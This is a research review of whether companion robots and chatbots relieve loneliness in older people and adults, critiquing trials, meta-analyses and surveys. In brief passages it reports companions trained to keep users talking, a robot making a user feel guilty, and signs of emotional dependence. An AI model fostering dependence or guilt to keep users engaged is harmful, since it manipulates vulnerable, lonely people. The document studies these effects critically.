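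Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may fail or even do harm. Laestadius said it would be a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some parts of their argument have better evidence than others.

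The best-supported finding is that people become attached even though they know the companion isn't human. Several studies of existing users have found this, including the interviews with Replika users. But people who were put off by knowing it was a machine may have stopped early, and a study of committed users would miss them. So knowing doesn't always prevent attachment, but it may still do so for some people.

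Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. In Higley's (2026) interview *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo explains that people often confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement or gossip from something that isn't human, and that decades of research show that sharing intimate details brings people closer. A reminder might therefore lead someone to confide more and become more attached. Each step is plausible, but evidence for the separate steps doesn't show that reminders increase attachment. If users already know that the companion is a machine, it is unclear why telling them again would make them much more open, though it could do so by bringing the fact to mind just as they decide whether to share something embarrassing.

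Reminders that a companion isn't human may also distress users. Campos-Castillo describes research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human. A reminder could worsen that sadness if it appears while someone is describing their loneliness, but might have little effect during a conversation about recipes. This is a good reason to test the timing, though the sadness users already feel doesn't show how much a reminder adds to it.

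The most serious claim is that reminders could increase the risk of suicide by prompting an isolated person to think of leaving this world to join the chatbot. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite a final message in which a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish. The message shows that the idea can occur to someone in crisis, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it. The possibility is serious enough to justify pausing routine reminders during a crisis and directing the person to human help.

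Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached, and both researchers call for more work on how reminders should be worded and timed. Their argument therefore consists of well-motivated predictions. It weakens the case for relying on reminders but doesn't show that reminders harm most users.

A trial could test the predictions by randomly assigning companion users to a single notice at the start, regular reminders, or reminders delayed until a pause in emotional conversations. It should include new users, because a reminder might have more effect before a bond forms. Researchers would record attachment, time spent, how much people confided and how distressed they felt after each reminder, and compare isolated users with others. They would need to follow people for months, and to have clinicians ready to step in because the possible harms include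 suicidal thoughts.

### False beliefs and social responses

Disclosure gives people information, so it can correct a false belief only if someone holds one. A Koko user can learn from it that no volunteer wrote the reply, and a Nastia user can learn that the character isn't flesh and blood. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults, describes less obvious mistakes. Some people may think a doctor reads what they type to a medical chatbot, while others don't realise that a person sometimes guides the device. A notice that reads only "this is a machine" would correct the first mistake but reinforce the second.

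The review also mentions older people who fear that their robot will forget them while they are away. Their worry doesn't depend on thinking the robot is human. Telling them honestly whether it will still recognise them and keep their settings would be more useful than a general reminder that it is a robot.

New York's notice says that the companion isn't human and can't feel human emotion. The second claim may be more informative, because many users are certain that their companion isn't a person but ambivalent about whether it cares. However, Schwitzgebel and Sebo would want any statement about feelings to convey experts' uncertainty, and a long explanation of that uncertainty every three hours would be hard to read, and users could easily ignore it.

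Other responses to a companion may not depend on beliefs. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that human-like cues trigger immediate emotional reactions without any reasoning about what the other party feels. If they are right, a user can smile at a warm greeting, or feel rude for leaving without saying goodbye, while knowing that they are talking to a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary may have responded to ELIZA in this way.

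The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Separation distress depended on how the model behaved, even though every version could truthfully have been labeled an AI. To weaken this response, a company would have to change how the companion talks.

Disclosure could still do more for informed users if it covered what they don't already know. Someone who has talked to a companion for two years hardly needs another reminder that it is software, but she might well want to know that the company can sell her conversations, has trained the character to keep her talking, or plans to replace the model next month.

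## Do companion robots help older people, and does human likeness matter?

Philosophers were debating robot pets for lonely older people before there was much evidence on whether the robots helped. Researchers have since given robots to more than a thousand older people and measured their loneliness. On average it fell, at least for a few weeks. It is less clear how much of the drop the robots caused, because many studies had no control group and in others a person accompanied the robot.

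### The pooled result

*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,083 participants. It averages the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled effect on loneliness was d = −0.59, where a negative value means less loneliness. The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was −0.92 to −0.26. On the UCLA loneliness scale, the pooled effect is a fall of about 6 points if scores have a standard deviation of 10, as in one earlier trial. No study with a stated length lasted more than 12 weeks.

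Eleven of the studies had no control group and only compared the same people before and after. They showed a smaller average effect (−0.40) than the eight controlled studies (−0.88). This is the opposite of what one would expect, because people who join a study when they are especially lonely tend to feel somewhat better later anyway, and some may report an improvement to please whoever brought the robot.

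Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous tests capture the benefit better. A simpler explanation is that the controlled studies' results vary so much that their average means little. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across these eight studies is about 1.0, larger than the average effect. In one study, 18 patients in a Turkish hospital received a robotic cat, and the estimated fall in loneliness was 1.9 standard deviations larger than in studies of people living at home. With only eight studies, one such result can raise the average a great deal.

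The interval printed for the controlled studies also appears to contain an error. It runs from −1.71 to 0.042, which includes zero, but the p-value of .042 implies that it should not. Such intervals are symmetrical around the average, here −0.88, so the upper limit should be about −0.04 and is almost certainly missing a minus sign. With the sign restored, the controlled studies show a benefit, but it could be anything from negligible to very large.

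A test for publication bias found the results lopsided, as they would be if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, so a shortage of studies showing increased loneliness may be natural. This doesn't fully resolve the problem, because even if robots had no effect, about half of small studies would find a slight increase in loneliness by chance. The true average effect is probably closer to zero than −0.59, though nobody can say by how much.

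The effect was about 0.4 larger in nursing homes and similar institutions than in people's own homes. Residents may benefit more because they have fewer chances to meet people. But seven of the eight controlled studies took place in institutions, while five of the six home studies had no control group, so the difference could come from study design. The evidence for an apparently stronger effect in Japan is even weaker, since it comes from one study of six people.

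Companies also helped run some of the research on robots in people's homes. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a project on loneliness run jointly by the insurer UnitedHealth, the robotic cat and dog maker Joy for All, and AARP, an American organisation for older people. The 293 American owners of animatronic pets in the meta-analysis, more than a quarter of its participants, seem to come from the same project.

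### A robot dog and a living dog

A few trials tested a robot against a stronger comparison than no intervention. *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared Sony's robot dog AIBO with Sparky, a dog that Marian Banks had adopted and trained. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), 38 residents of three homes in St. Louis received weekly half-hour visits from either Sparky or AIBO, or no visits, over eight weeks. A later review, *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, instead lists 42 residents in one home and classes the study as non-randomised.

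Loneliness fell in both groups that had visits, compared with the group that had none. Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008) reports that the dog and the robot did equally well statistically. But with about 13 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, of around d = 1.1, so the dog could have been considerably better than the robot without the study detecting it.

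Banks and colleagues also measured attachment, using a questionnaire adapted from one for pet owners. Residents became highly attached to both the living dog and AIBO. AIBO scored lower than the dog on questions about animal rights and welfare, but not on general attachment or on whether the animal took the place of people. Sparrow was therefore right that older people would grow fond of robot dogs, apparently after spending only half an hour a week with them.

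However, the most attached residents were not the ones whose loneliness fell most. Banks and colleagues conclude that attachment doesn't explain the benefit of either dog. If that is right, a designer could discourage attachment without making a robot less helpful, which would remove much of the conflict over companion design. But it would be unwise to rely on this result, because only about 25 people had visits, and a sample that small can reliably reveal only a strong correlation.

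Human contact is another possible explanation. Someone presumably brought the dog or the robot to each resident every week, and the control group got no such visit. Half an hour with a friendly person might relieve loneliness even without a dog or robot.

### Paro switched on and switched off

In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care facility to either the home's normal activities or hour-long sessions with Paro, the robot seal, twice a week for 12 weeks. The normal activities were crafts, films or bingo, according to the review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, which lists 17 people in each group and no main effect on quality of life.

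Loneliness fell more among residents who spent time with Paro, a robot seal. They also talked to Paro and touched it more than they did the home's dog, and more of them joined in conversations about it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from talking with other residents about Paro. That would still be a good reason to buy a Paro for a common room, but not for someone who lives alone.

The trials of AIBO and Paro each reported a clear reduction in loneliness. The review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined them and found an average of −0.51, but the interval, −1.24 to 0.22, included zero.

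*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland. Nine facilities used Paro, ten used the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and nine continued their usual care. Three times a week for ten weeks, an assistant handed over the seal using a fixed script, left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes and then collected it. In earlier Paro studies, a person had encouraged residents to interact with the seal, which made it hard to tell whether the seal or the person had helped.

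Other assistants coded videos of the residents, and care staff rated the residents' agitation. The table gives the differences over the ten weeks as d, ignoring the sign.

| Outcome | Paro compared with the disabled seal | Paro compared with usual care | Disabled seal compared with usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | – | – |
| Talking positively to or about it | 0.29 more | – | – |
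| Using it to engage with others | no clear difference | – | – |
| Pleasure | no clear difference | 0.20 more | no clear difference |
| Neutral mood | no clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Anger, anxiety or sadness | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Agitation on video | no clear difference | 0.12 less | no clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

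The seal's robotic functions held residents' attention but had no clear effect on mood or agitation beyond that of the seal with those functions turned off. Staff often left the agitation forms incomplete, so the last row is weaker evidence than the others.

Much of the early benefit came from novelty. In the first week, residents with the working seal showed clearly more pleasure than those with the disabled one (d = 0.59), but by the fifth week there was no longer a clear difference. Residents with Paro also showed more pleasure than those receiving usual care, but this difference shrank from 0.78 in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth and had disappeared five weeks after the sessions ended. Moyle and colleagues suggest that longer or more frequent sessions might have worked differently, which is reasonable because residents had only 45 minutes a week with the robot.

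The trial didn't measure loneliness, so it doesn't contradict the result from Auckland. It shows that a robot should be compared with a cheap object that looks the same, and few studies have done this. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a small study that did, in which 30 residents of a home for older people spent time with either Paro or a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to Paro than to the lion, and those with Paro reported less loneliness, but both groups interacted more with staff.

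An economic analysis of the Queensland trial, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO* (2018), found that Paro cost about $50 more per resident than usual care and the disabled seal about $37 more. Each point of reduced agitation cost almost the same, $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the disabled seal. These ratios are a poor basis for deciding what a care home should buy, because neither seal had a statistically clear effect on the agitation score used to calculate them. But Moyle and colleagues sensibly advise that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

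### A robot with people behind it

Most of these trials took place in care homes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) instead studied 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo, almost all of them women, with an average age of 82. Half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, while the others received nothing until the study ended.

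Among the 68 participants who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale with the robot and 0.6 points without it, a difference of 3.1 points (interval 0.4 to 5.9). Relative to the spread of starting scores, this is an effect of about d = 0.28, roughly half the size of the pooled result. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful.

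Wellbeing also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale. There was no clear change in the other six secondary outcomes: depression, self-rated health, laughter, confidence in managing one's health, trust in others and contact with other people. When researchers test seven outcomes, one can easily pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, so the improvement in wellbeing needs confirming.

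People wrote most of what BOCCO emo said in conversation. When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the message to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and participants averaged about five messages a day with them. Relatives could also type messages for the robot to speak, and one woman said she was very happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren this way. The robot itself provided scheduled greetings, quizzes and reminders, as well as a body and a voice.

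The trial therefore shows that a service combining a robot with human correspondents relieves loneliness a little over four weeks, but it can't show that the robot would do so alone. Participants said that human authorship made the conversations feel authentic, which fits the experiments in which people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. Murayama and Takase argue that the findings probably extend to automated robots, because users of those describe similar experiences. But a daughter's message is valuable mainly because she sent it, and users' similar descriptions don't show that automated robots have a similar effect on loneliness.

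A further trial could separate these contributions by giving one group the same operators by telephone or text message, and another group the same robot with replies written by a language model. If either group did as well as people who had both the robot and the operators, the part it lacked would have added little. If that part was the operators, the service could be run much more cheaply.

Participants with the robot had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives both before and after, which is mildly reassuring for those who fear that robots will displace human contact. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about eight fewer contacts a month to eight more, so the trial can't rule out a drop of a fifth.

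### Talking robots in ordinary use

The most favourable figures for ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations, come from its maker, Intuition Robotics. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), co-written by company employees, reports the company's customer survey. Of the 173 users who answered, 80% agreed that ElliQ's companionship made them feel less lonely, 74% rated their quality of life as at least "better" since getting it, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

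The company had approached 278 users, and those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. There was no control group, and ElliQ itself asked the questions. People are often reluctant to criticise someone to their face, and users who see the robot as a friend may be reluctant to criticise it too. Broadbent and colleagues also cite a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users in New York, some of whom were also in the first survey. This presumably means 95% of them reported feeling less lonely, since it is hardly credible that their loneliness almost vanished. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare ElliQ with other treatments for loneliness.

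Hyodol is a soft Korean doll, about 15 inches tall and dressed as a boy or girl. It reminds people to eat and take their medicine, tells stories, and selects what it says from more than 10,000 recorded lines. More than 10,000 older people on low incomes in South Korea have received one. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) describes a study in which 41 older Korean immigrants in the north-eastern United States were given the doll. Six returned it within a week and 11 more after four months, although they could have kept it for free. The other 24 wanted to keep it.

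This study includes people who gave the doll back, whom surveys of satisfied customers miss. The 24 people who kept the doll rated it 4.6 out of 5, but the 11 who returned it after four months rated it 2.4. On a three-question scale, loneliness fell by 0.8 points among those who kept the doll and 0.3 among those who returned it, but the difference could easily be chance. The study had no control group, so neither drop shows that the doll had any effect.

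An earlier report on the same participants found fewer depressive symptoms and better use of medicine after four months, again without a control group. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites other research with similar findings and describes a pilot of an upgraded Hyodol chatbot. Robots that use large language models could converse much better than the doll, which uses recordings. However, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* that the evidence on generative AI for older people was newer and less mature than the evidence on earlier conversational systems and robots.

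### Whether human likeness adds anything

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robots shaped like pets, robots shaped like people or babies, and voice assistants. They take this to mean that a robot's sophistication matters less than the trust and social meaning people attach to it. Their analysis cannot support that conclusion, partly because they did not test trust or social meaning as an explanation.

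The comparison of robot types was also very imprecise. Only 79 people, across four studies, had a human-shaped robot, and 44 of them had a robot baby. Loneliness fell by 0.33 standard deviations less with these robots than with robot pets, but the interval runs from 0.41 in their favour to 1.06 against them. The interval for voice assistants is wider, at about one standard deviation either way. Human likeness could therefore double the benefit or eliminate it, and this analysis would probably not have detected the difference.

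The categories are also not entirely clear-cut. The list of studies classifies a Korean robot called PIO as a pet, but a note below the list describes PIO as a variant of NAO, a humanoid. Only one of the four studies of human-shaped robots had a control group. Murayama and Takase report that it tested Pepper, a talking humanoid, with 12 care home residents for two weeks and found no significant change in loneliness. That study was far too small and short to show that humanoids don't work.

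The evidence is clearer that people don't need human likeness to become attached. People could become attached to AIBO, which looked like a dog, without it holding a conversation. LOVOT, a Japanese robot on wheels, coos, blinks and flaps its arms, but doesn't speak. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024) lent a LOVOT for a week to each of five women who lived alone in Singapore. Three compared it to a grandchild, and one of them called herself its grandmother. Another woman heard the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" in its noises.

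Removing a human face or voice would not prevent attachment, because people can become attached to a robot that makes eye contact and comes when called. Designers who want to discourage attachment might have to remove the responsiveness that makes a robot interesting. The Queensland trial suggests that removing it might do little harm to the mood of people with dementia after the first few weeks. The trial provides no evidence about people who live alone and want to talk.

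A talking robot can also do practical things that a robotic seal can't, such as reminding someone to take medicine or passing on a message from a relative. These are good reasons to make a robot talk, but it can do them without claiming to have feelings or a life story. To find out whether such claims help, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the robot's body and practical functions the same.

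### Distress, embarrassment and contact with staff

In the Queensland trial, residents showed slightly more anger with Paro than under usual care in the first and fifth weeks (d = 0.20 and 0.26). Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that a small group accounted for the difference. Some were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling it, and some because an assistant took it away. Their anger was not directed at the seal itself. There is no count of how many were upset by its removal.

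After only seven days with LOVOT, some of the women said they would miss it, and one sensed that it was sad to be leaving. Tan and colleagues suggest that the robot may have noticed her sadness, but she may just as well have read her own feelings into its eyes. Another felt bad about leaving it alone when she went out, and stayed in the living room so it wouldn't be lonely. This fits De Freitas's idea that companions appeal to people's wish to give care. It also shows that a robot can make an older person feel guilty without pleading.

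Short trials are poorly suited to detecting distress after a robot is taken away. In the Tokyo trial, company staff handed out the final questionnaire when they collected BOCCO emo, so the results can't show how participants felt the following week. A researcher could phone participants a month later at very little cost.

Embarrassment is harder to establish. Lee and colleagues found that people who returned Hyodol were less keen to show it to family and friends than people who kept it, scoring 3.4 compared with 4.6 out of 5. Those who returned it might have felt foolish owning a doll, or they might have had nothing good to say about it. Hardly anyone in either group found the doll scary or otherwise uncomfortable to be with.

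A talking robot can also be tiresome. Some ElliQ users were surprised or annoyed when it prompted them several times a day, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which older people found such robots rude, intrusive or patronising. Starting conversations makes a robot seem like company but can also make it unwelcome. An obvious remedy is to let people set how often it speaks first.

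None of this research shows that robots have reduced older people's contact with staff, and some of it suggests the reverse. The review *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* reports a controlled trial in which residents communicated better with nursing staff after using Paro. But researchers in such trials usually add a robot to existing care, so their results don't show how managers will use one. Moyle and colleagues say that Paro "should not be used to replace staff time" and recommend it for periods when staff are busy elsewhere. South Korea subsidises public healthcare institutions that adopt digital technology for older people because they are short of workers, so its care providers have a stronger reason to replace staff with robots than any trial has yet tested.

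## Do companion chatbots relieve adults' loneliness or displace other people?

Most of the robot trials involved older people and lasted no more than three months. Researchers have studied companion chatbots in adults of all ages, for anything from 15 minutes to a year. The results are most favourable to chatbots in the shortest studies and least favourable in the longest. But the long studies have weaker designs, because researchers can control what someone does for 15 minutes much more easily than for a year.

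The main worry is that companion chatbots displace other people. Time with a chatbot would make users lonelier in this way only if it replaced time with other people, rather than television or scrolling, and if that company would have relieved loneliness more than the chatbot does.

### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), online participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. One activity was talking to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, and another was talking to a stranger taking part in the same study.

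| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Texting with a chatbot they thought was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Texting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the stranger did, but the groups are too small to show that the two are equally good. Given the spread of the results, the true difference could be more than six points in either direction, almost as large as the relief. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube could also be due to chance. The second row is even harder to interpret because it covers only the 37% of people whom the researchers successfully deceived.

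De Freitas and colleagues looked at what produces the relief in a larger experiment with 1,381 people. Participants talked to a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant, or a chatbot that would only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, but didn't fall with the limited chatbot. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant. Statistically, feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than how well it handled the conversation. However, participants gave these ratings after the chat, when a better mood could have made them more generous.

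Asking people about loneliness just before a friendly chat may also hint at which answer the researchers want. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who talked to Jessie still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who talked to the limited chatbot, so the relief is probably real. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version, adds that neither distraction nor confiding in the chatbot is enough to explain the relief.

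The relief doesn't seem to build up over time. In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes every day, and on average their loneliness was 5.9 points lower after a session than just before it. Their loneliness also fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, but it fell by 1.4 points a day among 362 people who only answered the study's questions, perhaps because a daily check-in felt caring. In the 2026 review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

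### Two to four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or, as an enjoyable control activity, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.45 or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

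The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After one and two weeks, Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with others, which would suggest that the chatbot wasn't displacing other people. But the questions are about whether people want or need company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so people would also score higher if the chatbot had left them feeling short of company.

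People who most wanted company at the start of the trial came to see Replika as more human-like, though lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more human-like also reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with friends and family. Yet their scores on a separate 18-question scale of social health were no different, so users may overestimate how much a companion helps their other relationships. The trial also can't show that seeing Replika as human-like caused the reported effects, because people who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also readily credit it with improving their relationships.

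Texting a stranger may relieve loneliness more than texting a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared three daily activities over two weeks among 296 first-semester university students: texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texting a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive, and writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li and colleagues had expected the chatbot to do about as well as the peer.

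De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, either of which could help explain this result. A companion with a good memory might have done better. But a fellow student can become a friend or introduce someone to other people, an advantage that no improvement to Sam would remove. Texting each other also helps two lonely students at once. The result applies much less to someone who has no such peer within reach, and new students are unusually open to making friends.

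### Text, voice and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without AI.

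The study found that, after adjusting for time spent with ChatGPT, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though the difference in loneliness was only a few hundredths of a point on a four-point scale. These advantages faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. Heavy users of that voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use than heavy users of text.

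The adjustment for time makes even the small advantage of voice doubtful. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing them at six minutes a day sets typical talkers against unusually keen typers. This could make text look worse for people than it is. Still, the trial provides no evidence that an expressive voice, an obvious human-like cue, increased dependence at about six minutes a day. That leaves open whether it would do so for someone who talks to a companion for hours.

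Fang and colleagues also assigned conversation topics. People who discussed personal subjects, such as what they were grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. These findings don't fit the common assumption that intimate conversation makes people dependent on a chatbot.

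The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both stay at home and talk to ChatGPT for longer.

### Which comes first

Repeated surveys can show whether changes in chatbot use tend to precede or follow changes in loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

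The direction of the relationship between chatbot use and loneliness depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any loss of connection.

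Dunn thinks loneliness leads people to use AI, which may then make them lonelier. This is plausible, but the evidence for each effect comes from a different measure. If chatbot use pushed people away from others, that should eventually appear in the broader measure too. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Folk told 404 Media that "spiral" would be the wrong word, since other changes in someone's life could lead them both to use chatbots and to feel lonelier. He thinks the finding is consistent with people talking to AI when talking to a person would have been more rewarding. That would be displacement, but a survey showing use and loneliness rising in turn doesn't show what activity chatbot use replaced.

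### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users about the time they spent with other people. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both surveys covered how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. Six questions measured wellbeing, including life satisfaction, mood and loneliness.

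None of these kinds of use at the start directly predicted wellbeing a year later, once Zhang and colleagues had accounted for people's starting wellbeing and their later use. They did find small indirect effects. An indirect effect multiplies the links in a chain, and for intensity of use the two chains were:

Use at the start → use a year later → wellbeing: 0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Use a year later → time with people → wellbeing: (−0.17) × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

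By the first chain, someone who was one standard deviation above average in use at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later, or roughly 0.04 points on the study's seven-point scale. The results for confiding and companionship were about the same size. But the first chain was no longer clear for companionship when Zhang and colleagues went by people's stated main reason for using the app.

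In the second chain, as displacement predicts, heavy users spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people were worse off. But the chain's measures of use, contact and wellbeing all come from the same follow-up survey, so their order is an assumption. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away eight months into the study. She sees fewer people, feels worse and starts talking to Character.AI every night. Her answers would fit the chain even though the chatbot hadn't displaced anyone.

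The first survey also did not measure how much time people spent with others. Contact may have fallen as people used the app more, which displacement would require, or heavy users may have seen few people all along.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether timing mattered by estimating people's companion use between the two surveys. More use still went with lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. The estimates came from the same two surveys, so they can't replace a survey in the middle. If anything, the weakening suggests that low wellbeing is more closely linked to current use than to use a year ago.

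The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had stopped using Prolific, the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Those who came back had used Character.AI less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing. The dropout could make companions look worse than they are if contented heavy users were too busy to answer the second survey, or better if the users who had withdrawn most from other people ignored it.

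Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by modelling who was likely to return, but this can't fully remove differences that the model leaves out. The average life satisfaction scores, 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, are also hard to compare because the first includes hundreds of people who never came back and who tended to have higher wellbeing to begin with.

About a quarter of those who returned to the study had stopped using Character.AI, so many people evidently can give it up. But people who used the app intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after Zhang and colleagues accounted for whether companionship was their original reason for using it.

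### Which adults fare worse

Average effects this small could hide harm to some users and benefit to others. People with few social ties who look to a companion for emotional support report lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The underlying study surveyed users only once, so it can't show whether the companion lowered their wellbeing.

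Lonelier people also seem to benefit most from each conversation, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Part of this pattern may arise simply because their loneliness has more room to fall. But if the pattern holds, the users with the strongest reason to come back every evening are also the ones with the lowest wellbeing in surveys.

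People can feel cared for by an AI companion without being much less lonely than other users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sorts users into five groups, from those who treat their AI as a useful object to those who have an intimate bond with it. The groups with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but overall loneliness differed only slightly between groups. Companions may comfort people without repairing their social lives, or they may attract lonelier people and bring their loneliness down to the average. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

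A companion's role may matter too. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 248,830 Reddit posts to identify ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach. Strong attachment was more common with romantic partners than with most other roles. But signs of disruption to people's relationships and goals were more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

If that pattern is right, designers who worry only about romance are missing a risk. But Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from what people chose to post, without measuring their lives directly. The disorder may also have come first, since people whose lives are already in disorder have good reason to want a coach.

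*From Reliance to Overreliance* examines chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5%. These figures suggest that relying on a companion is much more common than being harmed by it, but transcripts show only the harm that someone mentions, and a user who has stopped seeing his brother may never bring it up.

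### How relief and loneliness can both be real

The experiments and the long-term surveys make different comparisons, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be true. De Freitas and colleagues compared how people felt with how they had felt 15 minutes earlier. The surveys compare people who use companions a lot with people who use them less. Someone can feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the year than a person who uses companions less.

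A chatbot could cheer someone up in the short term while displacing his friends. Suppose he used to spend a free hour each evening phoning friends and now spends it talking to a chatbot. The chatbot cheers him up as much as a phone call would have, but the calls also led to invitations and kept the friendships going. After a year, he has lost touch with two friends. The trial by Li and colleagues, in which only texting a person helped, gives some support to this explanation.

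Lonely people being more likely to use chatbots would produce the same figures, even if the chatbots did no harm. If the man was already lonely and used to spend the hour watching television, the chatbot improves his evenings without taking time from other people. He would still report being lonely in a survey, because he was lonely when he started and the relief wears off by morning. He would also report using the chatbot more in his worst months, just as people take more painkillers when they are in pain.

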